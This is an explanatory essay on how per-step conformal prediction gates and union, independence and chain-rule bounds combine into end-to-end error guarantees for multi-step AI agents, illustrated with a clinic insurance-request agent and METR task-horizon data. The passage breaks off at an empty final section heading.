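# How error guarantees for single steps combine over a multi-step AI task

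## Steps, gates and the error that has to be bounded

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task largely on its own. It makes a plan, looks up documents, calls other programs and uses the results to decide what to do next. Each decision or output is a step, and one complete pass from the request to the final result is a run. T is the number of steps in a run. A common safeguard against wrong steps is to let the system act only on outputs that look safe and to send the others to a person. Statistical methods can bound how often a wrong output passes this check. This bound applies to a single decision, but the person relying on the agent needs one for the whole task.

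A clinic might use an agent to prepare requests asking a health insurer to pay for a treatment. The agent takes T = 20 steps: it reads the patient's file, finds the policy, compares the case with the insurer's medical criteria, fills in a form field by field and sends it. The clinic can tolerate failure on at most 5% of requests, so the target for the end-to-end error, written ε, is 5%. This error is the probability that a run fails without the system having stopped it.

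Agents roughly like this exist. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners with 86 systems in production or pilot use. One team had an insurance-approval agent with a fixed order of subtasks (coverage lookup, review of medical necessity, identification of risks), and the interviews also found pipelines of twenty or more subtasks. Twenty steps without a person is still fairly long for the surveyed systems, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened and 47% ran fewer than five. These percentages are rough because the data date from 2025 and lean towards the researchers' own professional networks. Teams said they deliberately restrict autonomy to keep their systems reliable.

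### What counts as a failure

Bounding a failure rate requires a definition of failure. The simplest is a wrong final result, as when the form reaches the insurer with the wrong diagnosis code. A stricter definition counts the run as failed if any accepted step is wrong, even if a later step corrects the error. A third counts only errors in irreversible actions, such as sending the form, making a payment or deleting a record.

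If twenty right steps always produce a right form, then every wrong form comes from a run with at least one wrong step, so a bound on how often runs contain a wrong step also bounds how often forms are wrong. A bound on wrong forms does not bound runs with a wrong step, because an agent that opens the wrong patient's file, notices and goes back can still deliver a right form.

Irreversible actions need separate treatment because a check of the final result comes too late. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. The wrong choice may start a fire, so the check has to come before the robot moves.

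The success rate can depend a lot on how success is defined. In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues got a correct plan 87% of the time but a completed task only 76% of the time. Their guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. With a robot arm that sorted toy food, the gap was small, at 76% against 74%. In the kitchen, a guarantee of "task success" that covered only the plan would have been badly wrong.

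For the insurance agent, a run fails if the system acts on at least one wrong step. Gates on single steps can directly bound the probability of such a failure, and the same bound applies to the probability of a wrong form. A run in which the agent stops and asks takes up somebody's time, but it does not count towards the end-to-end error.

### The gate, and two ways to count its errors

A gate is a rule that either accepts an output or abstains, which means not acting on the output and instead asking a person, using a stronger model or stopping. Most gates compare a confidence score with a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two papers by Chow (1957 and 1970) on the tradeoff between the share of cases rejected and the error rate among the rest. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do something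 similar. A language model scores each answer, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The error rate at such a threshold is unknown until someone tests it on labelled cases.

Even with labelled cases, there are two error rates to report. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 880 right and 120 wrong, and two different gates sort them.

| | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Abstained | Joint error | Selective risk |
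|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 780 | 20 | 200 | 20/1,000 = 2% | 20/800 = 2.5% |
| Gate B | 80 | 20 | 900 | 20/1,000 = 2% | 20/100 = 20% |

Joint error is the probability, over all inputs, that the gate accepts an output and the output is wrong. Selective risk is the probability that an accepted output is wrong. It equals the joint error divided by the share of outputs the gate accepts, so the two are nearly equal for a gate that accepts almost everything and differ more for a gate that abstains often. Gates A and B have the same joint error, but gate B's selective risk is eight times gate A's.

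*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends selective risk for telling a patient how far to trust a prediction that the system has already accepted. For judging the system as a whole, it recommends joint error, which it calls "generalized risk", because that measure also includes the cases that the gate rejects. The clinic's 5% is a joint figure because it is a share of all requests. An insurer's clerk who sees only the forms that got through would want to know the selective risk.

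A gate that never accepts anything has a joint error of zero. A bound on joint error therefore means little without the help rate, which is the share of steps, or of runs, in which the system requests help.

### How split conformal prediction sets the threshold

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed from the late 1990s on, is a way to choose the threshold so that the error rate is known in advance. For each new case, it uses a calibration set of n labelled examples to build a prediction set, which contains the answers that the method cannot rule out. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration examples separate from the model's training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it roughly as follows.

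1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when an answer fits the case badly. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration examples, and sort the n scores.
3. Take as threshold the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up. Here α is the error level that one is willing to allow.
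4. For a new case, put into the prediction set every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the clinic has 99 past cases for the step that chooses a diagnosis code, each labeled with the right code. If it allows an error level of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

A counting argument shows why this works. The score of the new case's right answer and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If the new case is statistically like the old ones and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the prediction set contains the right code with probability 90%. This holds even if the model or the score is poor, but the sets then grow, eventually becoming useless.

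The sets also grow as α shrinks. At α = 5%, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score. For any α below 1/(n + 1), here 1%, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the threshold as infinite, so the set contains every answer.

To make a gate out of this, let the system act when the set has one member and ask when it has more. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, work through a question with four possible answers, in a system where a small model hands the questions that it cannot settle to a larger one. They sample the small model 16 times and get answer A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The score of an answer is the share of samples that did not give it: 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.94 for C and D. If the threshold is 0.50, only A is in the set and the system acts on it. If the threshold is 0.80, the set is A and B, and the question goes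 to the larger model. (The paper attaches the lower threshold to a small α. By its own formula a small α gives the higher one.)

A set can also be empty, which Dou and colleagues treat as a reason to defer too. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain that an empty set suggests the case is unlike anything in the calibration data, while a set with two labels suggests the method cannot distinguish between them in that case.

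In Ren and colleagues' robot system, the language model proposes four next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". When more than one option remains, a person picks one of them, or halts the robot if the right action is missing. The guarantee assumes that this person answers correctly.

The gate bounds the joint error, which is the probability that the system acts and is wrong, by α. The system acts only when the set has one member. If it acts and is wrong, the right answer was missing from the set, which happens with probability at most α.

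Selective risk can be much higher. For problems with two labels Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive it as

(α − P(empty set)) / P(one-member set).

In one of their experiments, no setting produced one-member sets for more than about 40% of cases. A gate with that acceptance rate, a level of 10% and no empty sets would be wrong on 0.10/0.40 = 25% of the outputs it accepts. Someone who takes the gate's "90% guarantee" to describe the accepted outputs would underestimate their error rate by a factor of two and a half. Dou and colleagues can apply the level α to the accepted answers only by assuming that acceptance preserves coverage, and they acknowledge that split conformal prediction alone does not imply this. Other methods target selective risk directly. *Learn then Test* (2021), for instance, estimates the error only on calibration examples that pass the threshold.

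All of this assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population meet this condition. It also holds for a diagnosis-code gate calibrated on a random sample of last year's requests, provided that this year's requests are of the same kind. It is harder to establish whether the condition holds within a run, where each step depends on what the agent did before.

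### The average calibration set and the one in hand

The 90% in the example is an average over both new cases and all the calibration sets that the clinic might have drawn. But the clinic draws only one set and uses the resulting threshold for thousands of requests. If the 99 cases in that set happened to be easy, the threshold will be too low for all of those requests.

Coverage, the probability that a new prediction set contains the right answer, varies with the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates, following Vovk, report that for independent draws without ties, the coverage for a fixed set of n calibration cases follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ and α is the target miss rate. With 99 cases and a target of 10%, this is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is the intended 90%, but the true miss rate exceeds 10% in about 46% of calibration draws and exceeds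 roughly 15% in one draw out of twenty. With 1,000 cases, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

A stronger guarantee therefore has two numbers in it: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate on new cases is at most α. The δ is the chance that the certificate as a whole is wrong, and it should not be confused with a share of runs. Ren and colleagues use this form. In the present notation, with α̂ for the level at which one actually sets the threshold, their formula states that with probability 1 − δ

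P(right answer in the set | calibration set) ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; n + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(n + 1)α̂⌋.

The right-hand side is the δ-quantile of the Beta distribution, the value that the coverage falls below with probability δ. One lowers α̂ until this value reaches 1 − α. Ren and colleagues use n = 400 and δ = 0.01. With these values, a target failure rate of 15%, which they use in several experiments, requires an α̂ of about 11%.

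With 99 cases, the clinic has to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th to be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 10%. Using the 94th would leave a 6% chance that the miss rate exceeds 10%, compared with about 2.5% for the 95th. Using the higher score makes the sets larger, and the agent asks more often.

*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) restates another bound, which is easier to compute but much looser. It says that the miss rate exceeds α + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at most δ. With 99 cases, α = 10% and δ = 5%, this bound is 22%, compared with about 15% from the Beta distribution.

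The two-number form is usually right for a certificate, because whoever signs it is responsible for the result from a single calibration set. The average form needs fewer labels and may be enough for a system that recalibrates often on fresh data.

The clinic can now fit a gate to each of the twenty steps and state, for each gate, a level α that bounds the joint error, either on average or with confidence 1 − δ. But its 5% target applies to whole requests, so it still needs to know what bound holds for a request when all twenty step bounds hold.

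## Adding up per-step error bounds

Let E_t be the event that the system acts on a wrong output at step t. The clinic's agent fails on a request if at least one of E_1, …, E_20 occurs.

### The union bound

Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the agent acts on a wrong output at step 3 in 50 requests and at step 7 in 50 requests. At most 100 requests then contain either error, and fewer than 100 if some contain both. The same count works for any number of steps and gives the union bound:

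P(run fails) ≤ P(E_1) + … + P(E_T) ≤ α_1 + … + α_T

Here α_t is the level of the gate at step t, an upper bound on P(E_t). If all gates have the same level α, the right-hand side is Tα.

If each of twenty gates has an error bound of 5%, the bounds add up to 20 × 5% = 100%, which is useless. To get the total down to 5%, the clinic has to run each gate at an error bound of 5%/20 = 0.25%.

Lowering the 100% bound requires information about how errors at different steps relate. If each request causes an error at exactly one of the twenty gates, and each gate is affected equally often, every gate stays within its 5% limit but every run fails. Only 5% of runs fail if all twenty gates make their errors on the same requests.

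The union bound holds for any dependence between the steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) states it for any chain of decisions with a bound on each error probability, whatever method produced the bounds. A pipeline can therefore use a conformal gate at one step and a different kind of check at another. But the union bound requires a strict error level at every step. In Li's example, a 10% target for three steps leaves about 3.3% for each, and the prediction sets get so large that the agent has to ask much more often.

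The whole run gets the same kind of guarantee as its steps. If the twenty bounds hold on average over calibration sets, so does their sum, but Li points out that the particular gates in use may still exceed it. A guarantee for those gates needs the two-number form, and the δs also add up. If δ is 5% for each of the twenty gates, the probability that at least one bound is false could be as high as 100%. To be 95% sure of the whole certificate, the clinic needs 99.75% confidence in each gate.

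### What independence would buy

If errors at different steps are independent, the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. With an error probability of α at every step,

P(run fails) = 1 − (1 − α)^T

If each of twenty steps has a 5% chance of error, the probability that all go right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so about 64% of runs fail. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the inequality ln(1 − α) ≤ −α to derive a simpler bound. For T steps with error rate α, the probability of success is at most e^(−αT), so it falls exponentially with the number of steps.

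Warnings about long AI workflows usually rest on this calculation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses it to show that a model with 99% accuracy per step completes 90.4% of ten-step tasks but only 36.6% of hundred-step tasks. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, applies it to calibrated pipelines, where three independent stages, each allowed a 10% error rate, give 0.9³ = 72.9% joint coverage. (This is the minimum, since a stage may err less often than its limit allows, although Kotte calls it the maximum.) When Kotte extended a text-processing pipeline with synthetic stages, joint coverage fell to about 53% at six stages, which matches the formula.

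For the twenty-step agent, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Error probability per step | Union bound | Failure rate if steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 64.2% |
| 1% | 20% | 18.2% |
| 0.25% | 5% | 4.9% |

The gap is wide in the first row, but nobody would certify an agent that fails on 64% of its tasks. At the clinic's target it almost disappears. Setting 1 − (1 − α)^20 equal to 5% and solving for α gives

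α = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.256%

compared with 0.25% from the union bound. Adding more steps hardly changes this. At a 5% target, the independence formula never allows a per-step level more than 2.6% above the union bound's, however long the run is.

The union bound overstates the risk only by counting runs with several errors more than once, and such runs are rare when each error is rare. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) expands the product formula into the sum of the step risks, minus the sum of the products over all pairs of steps, plus smaller terms. Twenty steps form 190 pairs. At 0.25% per step, the pair terms subtract 190 × 0.0025², or about 0.12 percentage points. At 5% per step they subtract 47.5 points, and the later terms matter too.

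Statisticians call the union-bound allocation the Bonferroni correction and the independence version the Šidák correction. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) tried both ways of dividing its allowed chance of error among the statements behind a certificate for a document-search system. Switching to Šidák changed the certified figure from 0.709 to 0.693, a difference the paper calls "second order". An agent's twelfth step depends on the first eleven, so independence is hard to justify, and at a 5% target there is little benefit in assuming it.

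### The chain rule

The product formula also holds without independence if the right probabilities go into it. Let h_t be the probability of an error at step t given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that two steps both go right is the probability that the first does, times the probability that the second does given that the first did. Repeating this for T steps gives

P(run succeeds) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T)

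Lin, Lan and colleagues stress in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that this is exact for any dependence between steps, as long as the conditional probabilities exist. If every h_t is at most h, the run fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − h)^T. A conditional error rate of 0.256% at each step therefore keeps the twenty-step agent's failure probability within 5%.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a related result for runs of varying length. Suppose that in every situation the agent reaches, the probability of an error, given everything that has happened so far, is at most ε′. Then a run that needs at most L steps fails with probability at most L × ε′. If the limit on the error probability varies between situations, the probability of failure is at most the expected sum of the limits along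 the run. This result suits an agent that handles some requests in eight steps and others in twenty.

Ordinary per-step calibration does not guarantee either condition. If a gate for the diagnosis code is calibrated on all past cases at that step, its error rate is bounded over all those cases together, including runs in which the agent had already made a mistake, such as opening the wrong file. The chain rule requires the error rate among runs without an earlier mistake, which can be higher or lower than the overall rate.

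Lin and colleagues give an example in which one fair coin decides whether each of two steps succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time and so does the run. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the run never does. Multiplying the two overall success rates gives 25% in both cases, which is wrong because the second step's success rate after a correct first step is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, rather than 50%.

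A per-step level does imply a weak limit on the conditional rate:

h_t ≤ α / P(all earlier steps right)

In the example where every request has one awkward item, each gate has an overall error rate of 5%. Before step 11, half of the runs are still free of errors, so h_11 is 5%/50% = 10%. Before step 20, only 5% are, and all of them fail at that step. If each gate's overall rate is 0.25% instead, at least 95.25% of runs reach step 20 without an error, and h_20 cannot exceed about 0.26%. Mistaking the overall rate for the conditional one can therefore be serious with looser gates, but it does little harm at these strict levels. Twenty gates with an overall rate of 0.256% each could fail on at most 5.12% of runs, instead of 5%.

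The clinic could calibrate the conditional rate directly by using, for each step, only past runs in which all earlier steps were right. It would need labels for those earlier steps too, and Lin and colleagues note that fewer runs are usable at later steps. With 1,000 runs and a conditional error rate of 5% per step, about 377 would be left for step 20. Calibrating this way would raise the permitted level only from 0.25% to 0.256%, so the union bound is the better choice at the clinic's target.

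### Splitting the budget between steps

The levels can differ between steps. The union bound holds for any α_1, …, α_T that sum to at most the target, so the clinic can give a hard step more of the 5% and an easy step less.

A short version of the agent might have three steps: opening the patient's file, finding the insurer's policy and choosing the diagnosis code. Suppose the clinic has tried each gate on past cases and counted how many questions per 100 requests that gate would send to a person.

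| | Level 0.5% | Level 1.67% | Level 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Find the policy | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Choose the code | 45 | 30 | 15 |

An equal split gives each step a third of 5%, about 1.67%, and leads to 1 + 2 + 30 = 33 questions per 100 requests. Allowing 0.5% for each of the first two steps and 4% for the third also adds up to 5%, but leads to only 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 questions. A strict level adds few questions at the easy gates because their scores separate right from wrong outputs well. Giving the 4% to the file step instead would raise the total to 1 + 4 + 45 = 50 questions.

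In general, a small amount of budget is worth moving from one step to another as long as this saves more questions at the second step than it adds at the first. The clinic may also want to weight the questions, since one about a diagnosis code takes a doctor's time and one about a file takes only a clerk's. Published pipelines can split the budget very unevenly. For example, Kotte searched over allocations for a 10% target and found a split of 9%, 0.5% and 0.5%.

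*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for dividing an error budget across a cascade, where a small model answers what it can and passes the remaining questions to larger models. The rules depend on each model's cost, how many questions reach it and how often its accepted answers are wrong. A rule that gives cheaper models more of the error budget raised accuracy per unit of cost by 10.6% to 46.7% over an equal split, depending on the benchmark. These results used an error budget of 45%, so they are weak evidence about how much a good split would save at 5%.

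The clinic must choose its split before looking at the data used to certify that split. If it tried fifty splits on the same cases and kept the one with the fewest questions, it would tend to pick one whose errors happened to be rare in those cases. Sun and colleagues avoid this by building candidate splits on one part of their data, choosing between them on a second part, and certifying the chosen split on a third. If the split fails certification, they do not deploy it.

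The chance that a bound is false, δ, can also be divided unequally among the steps. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compared equal and optimal divisions of δ in 7,200 configurations with known error rates. The optimal division increased certified coverage, roughly the share of traffic the system may handle under a certificate, by 0.038 on average, with a median gain of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.288. An equal division therefore seems good enough for most systems, though a few would lose a lot of coverage.

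### Gates with a bound on selective risk

Some calibration methods bound the selective risk of a gate instead of its joint error. Such a bound can enter the sum after a conversion. Let a_t be the probability that a run reaches step t and the gate there accepts the output without help, and let r_t be the selective risk among those outputs. The probability of acting on a wrong output at step t is then a_t × r_t, and the union bound becomes

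P(run fails) ≤ a_1 r_1 + … + a_T r_T

In the cascades that Sun and colleagues study, these contributions add up exactly, because the system accepts at most one answer to each question. The clinic's agent can accept several errors in one run. The sum counts such a run more than once, so for the agent it is only an upper bound.

The sum also depends on what happens after the agent asks for help. Suppose each of the twenty gates accepts 95% of the outputs that reach it and has a selective risk of 0.25%. If a person answers each question correctly and the run continues, every run reaches every step, and the bound is 20 × 0.95 × 0.25% = 4.75%. If the agent instead gives up on a request at the first question, fewer runs reach the later steps. If acceptances are independent, a_t is 0.95^t and the bound drops to about 3%. It drops because the agent does less work, finishing only 36% of requests.

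The clinic can estimate the a_t values from its logs without labels, but these values may change. A gate that starts accepting more outputs adds more error, even if its selective risk stays the same. Setting every a_t to 1 is always safe and makes the bound the sum of the selective risks.

The clinic still has to measure the help rate of whole runs separately. As Li points out, the probability that at least one prediction set makes the system ask for help generally differs from the probability that at least one set lacks the right answer.

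### From all requests to the unaided ones

The clinic's 5% is a share of all requests. A manager who wants to send off without review every form that the agent completed by itself needs the error rate among those forms. If u is the share of runs that need no help at any step, then

P(run fails | no help) ≤ ε / u

The worst case is that all failures fall among the unaided runs.

If each of the twenty gates independently accepts with probability 95%, u is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent completes about 358 unaided. A joint error of 5% allows 50 failures, and if all of them are among the 358, the error rate there is 14%. The certificate still holds, but the manager would be sending off nearly three times as many bad forms per hundred as they might expect from the 5% figure. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% on the unaided forms, the clinic would need to lower the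 joint error to 1.8%, which leaves only 0.09% per step under the union bound.

The 36% depends on acceptances being independent. If the same 5% of requests cause all the questions, 95% of runs finish unaided and the bound on their error is 5.3%. If every run gets exactly one question, no run is unaided. The clinic should therefore count the unaided runs in its logs instead of calculating u from the help rates of single steps.

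The conversion matters most for systems that intervene often. Opoku and Banahene set a target of 8% for the joint error, which is the probability that a system accepts a run and the run is a failure. In one of their stress tests, a baseline called prompt-only calibration had a joint error of 5.0% after conditions had worsened, which is below the target. But it intervened in 79% of runs over the whole test. Dividing 5.0% by the remaining 21% suggests that about a quarter of the accepted runs were failures. The figure is rough because the error rate covers only the period after the change, while the intervention rate covers the whole test.

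The same issue comes up with software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care. According to *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), split conformal prediction controls the marginal fraction of genuine alarms that are suppressed, but not what share of the suppressed alarms are genuine.

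## When failures at different steps overlap

The union bound covers the worst case, in which no two errors occur in the same run. Real errors probably overlap to some degree, because a single problem, such as a badly scanned patient file, can mislead an agent at several steps.

### The range of the run's error

For any dependence between the steps, with E_t again the event that the system acts on a wrong output at step t,

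max P(E_t) ≤ P(run fails) ≤ P(E_1) + … + P(E_T)

The upper bound is the union bound. The lower bound holds because every run with an error at the worst step fails. Opoku and Banahene prove both inequalities for a run-level risk score built from step scores between 0 and 1. If each step score is either 0 or 1, averaging over runs gives the bounds above.

If twenty gates each err on exactly 5% of requests, the share of requests with at least one error ranges from 5%, when all the gates err on the same requests, to 100%, when no two gates err on the same request. If each gate errs on 0.25% of requests, the range is 0.25% to 5%. Partial overlap can produce any value in between.

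### A common cause

Suppose 10% of the clinic's requests are hard, perhaps because the patient has a rare disease that the insurer's policy barely mentions. On a hard request, each of the twenty steps fails with probability one half, independently of the others. On other requests, no step fails. Each step then has an error rate of 10% × 50% = 5% across all requests.

A hard request gets through all twenty steps without an error with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Practically all hard requests fail and no others do, so about 10% of runs fail. If errors were independent at the same 5% per step, 64% would fail. Runs average one error in both cases, but with a common cause the errors all fall in the hard runs, about ten in each, and each of those runs counts as one failure.

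When failures overlap, the true failure rate can be far below the union bound even at strict error levels, where independent failures would bring it only slightly below. If only 0.5% of requests are hard, each gate errs on 0.25% of requests and the union bound is 5%, but the true failure rate is 0.5%. A clinic that knew its errors overlapped this way could let each gate err on 2.5% of requests, ten times what the union bound allows, and still meet its 5% target. However, it can't tell from the error rates of single steps whether its errors overlap this way.

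The drawback is that all the failures occur on one kind of request. In the original example, the agent fails on nearly every patient with a rare disease, and a guarantee that averages over all requests allows this. The failure rate also depends entirely on the mix of requests. If the share of hard requests doubles from 10% to 20%, the run's error rate doubles too. But if the staff can recognise hard requests in advance, they can handle those requests themselves and avoid every failure.

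The common cause also lowers the conditional error rate, the chance of an error at a step given that all earlier steps were right, from 5% at step 1 to 2.6% at step 2, 1.4% at step 3 and about 0.01% at step 10. The rate falls because the hard requests drop out of the group that is still free of errors, not because any step gets easier. Someone who saw only these rates might mistakenly conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it goes along.

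### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

The clinic could try to measure the overlap by computing the correlation between errors at each pair of steps. In the example, any two steps both fail on 10% × 25% = 2.5% of requests, which gives a correlation of 0.47.

Now suppose that all twenty steps fail together on 2.5% of requests, that exactly one step, chosen at random, fails on another 50%, and that no step fails on the rest. Each step still fails on 2.5% + 50%/20 = 5% of requests, and any two still fail together on 2.5%, so the pairwise correlations are also unchanged. But the run's error rate is now 52.5% instead of 10%.

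The pairs do rule out anything worse than 52.5%. For a run with N errors, N − N(N − 1)/20 is at least 1 whenever N lies between 1 and 20. Averaging over all runs gives

P(run fails) ≤ (sum of step errors) − (2/20) × (sum of pair probabilities)

which is 100% − 0.1 × 190 × 2.5% = 52.5%. To narrow the range further, the clinic would need the error rates of triples and larger groups of steps, and twenty steps form more than a million such groups. It is easier to label whole runs as failed or not.

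### The half-life model

If errors arrive independently and at a constant rate, an agent's success rate should fall exponentially with the length of the task. The research organisation METR has relevant data, which compare AI agents' success on software tasks with the time human experts need for the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts 50% success, and the 80% horizon as the time at which it predicts 80% success.

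Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need. With h for the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, because a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole. The probability is the same whether an hour's work counts as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

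Solving for 80% success gives

80% horizon = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 h

Ord compared this with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. He also found that an exponential curve fitted the success rates of six agents about as well as METR's curve, which has one more parameter.

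### The horizons of newer models

The discrepancy was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

The 50% horizon estimate is very uncertain. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and says it is worse for Opus 4.5. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is 1 hour 49 minutes. At that value, a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is close to the reported 27 minutes.

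METR (2026) later enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Zhao (2026) refitted the curves on both suites in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The table shows Zhao's refits and METR's official values, with all times in minutes. The 80% horizons for the refits are calculated from the slopes of the fitted curves.

| Model | Suite and fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon from the fitted curve |
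|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original, official | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original, official | 289 | 93 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original, refit | 132 | 42 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | enlarged, refit | 294 | 95 | 52 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | enlarged, refit | 465 | 150 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged, refit | 664 | 214 | 68 |

The refit on the original suite removes most of the gap for Opus 4.5, mainly by lowering the 50% horizon. Zhao used only tasks with at least two runs and did not follow METR's official procedure, so the two fits are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap shrinks so much under another reasonable analysis that it is weak evidence about any one model.

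The direction of the gap is more consistent. In all fifteen fits that Zhao lists for leading models, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is between about 0.10 and 0.29, below the 0.322 that the half-life model predicts. METR's first paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with a predicted three times or so. The newest models add little evidence for now, because METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

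### What the gap can mean

One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and sixteen hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but over the whole suite its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes. The half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes from that 50% horizon. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

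There is good evidence for such differences. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. METR normally starts six runs per task, and if every one of those tasks had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 3% of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Repeated runs of a system on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while a statistical model that treats runs as independent predicted about 60%. This resembles the common-cause example, where whether a run fails depends largely on the request.

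Researchers disagree about how far these differences move the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from February 2026, models the spread in difficulty explicitly and estimates the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. In the discussion below it, a statistician who works with METR objected that METR's curve already reflects the spread because it is fitted to all tasks of each length. The statistician's own model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

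Agents may also repair their errors, so that a failed subtask no longer makes the whole task fail. Success on long tasks would then fall more slowly than a constant failure rate implies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports, based on about sixty transcripts, that newer models adapt to mistakes more often, while older ones tended to repeat actions that had failed.

By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. He now favoured a curve with an extra parameter κ:

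S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Ord reports values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With κ = 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. The official figure is 27 minutes, which would require a κ of about 0.48. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower κ than other agents, was puzzled that it did not, and suspected noise.

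The shape of the fitted curve matters too. METR does not collect the tasks on which an agent succeeds 80% of the time and measure their length. It reads both horizons off one curve,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and setting S(t) to 0.8 gives a ratio of 4^(−1/β). The ratio is therefore just another way to state the slope β, and successes on a few long tasks or failures on a few short ones can change it. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which METR's curve cannot reproduce. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls inside this flat region, where a small change in the predicted success rate can move the horizon a lot.

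The choice of curve matters even more at the success rates the clinic needs. If METR's curve passes through both official horizons of Opus 4.5, it predicts 95% success only on tasks shorter than two minutes. With the same 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts 95% success on tasks of up to 21 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges that METR's dataset is too small to measure the 95% horizon with confidence.

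### What horizons cannot show about single steps

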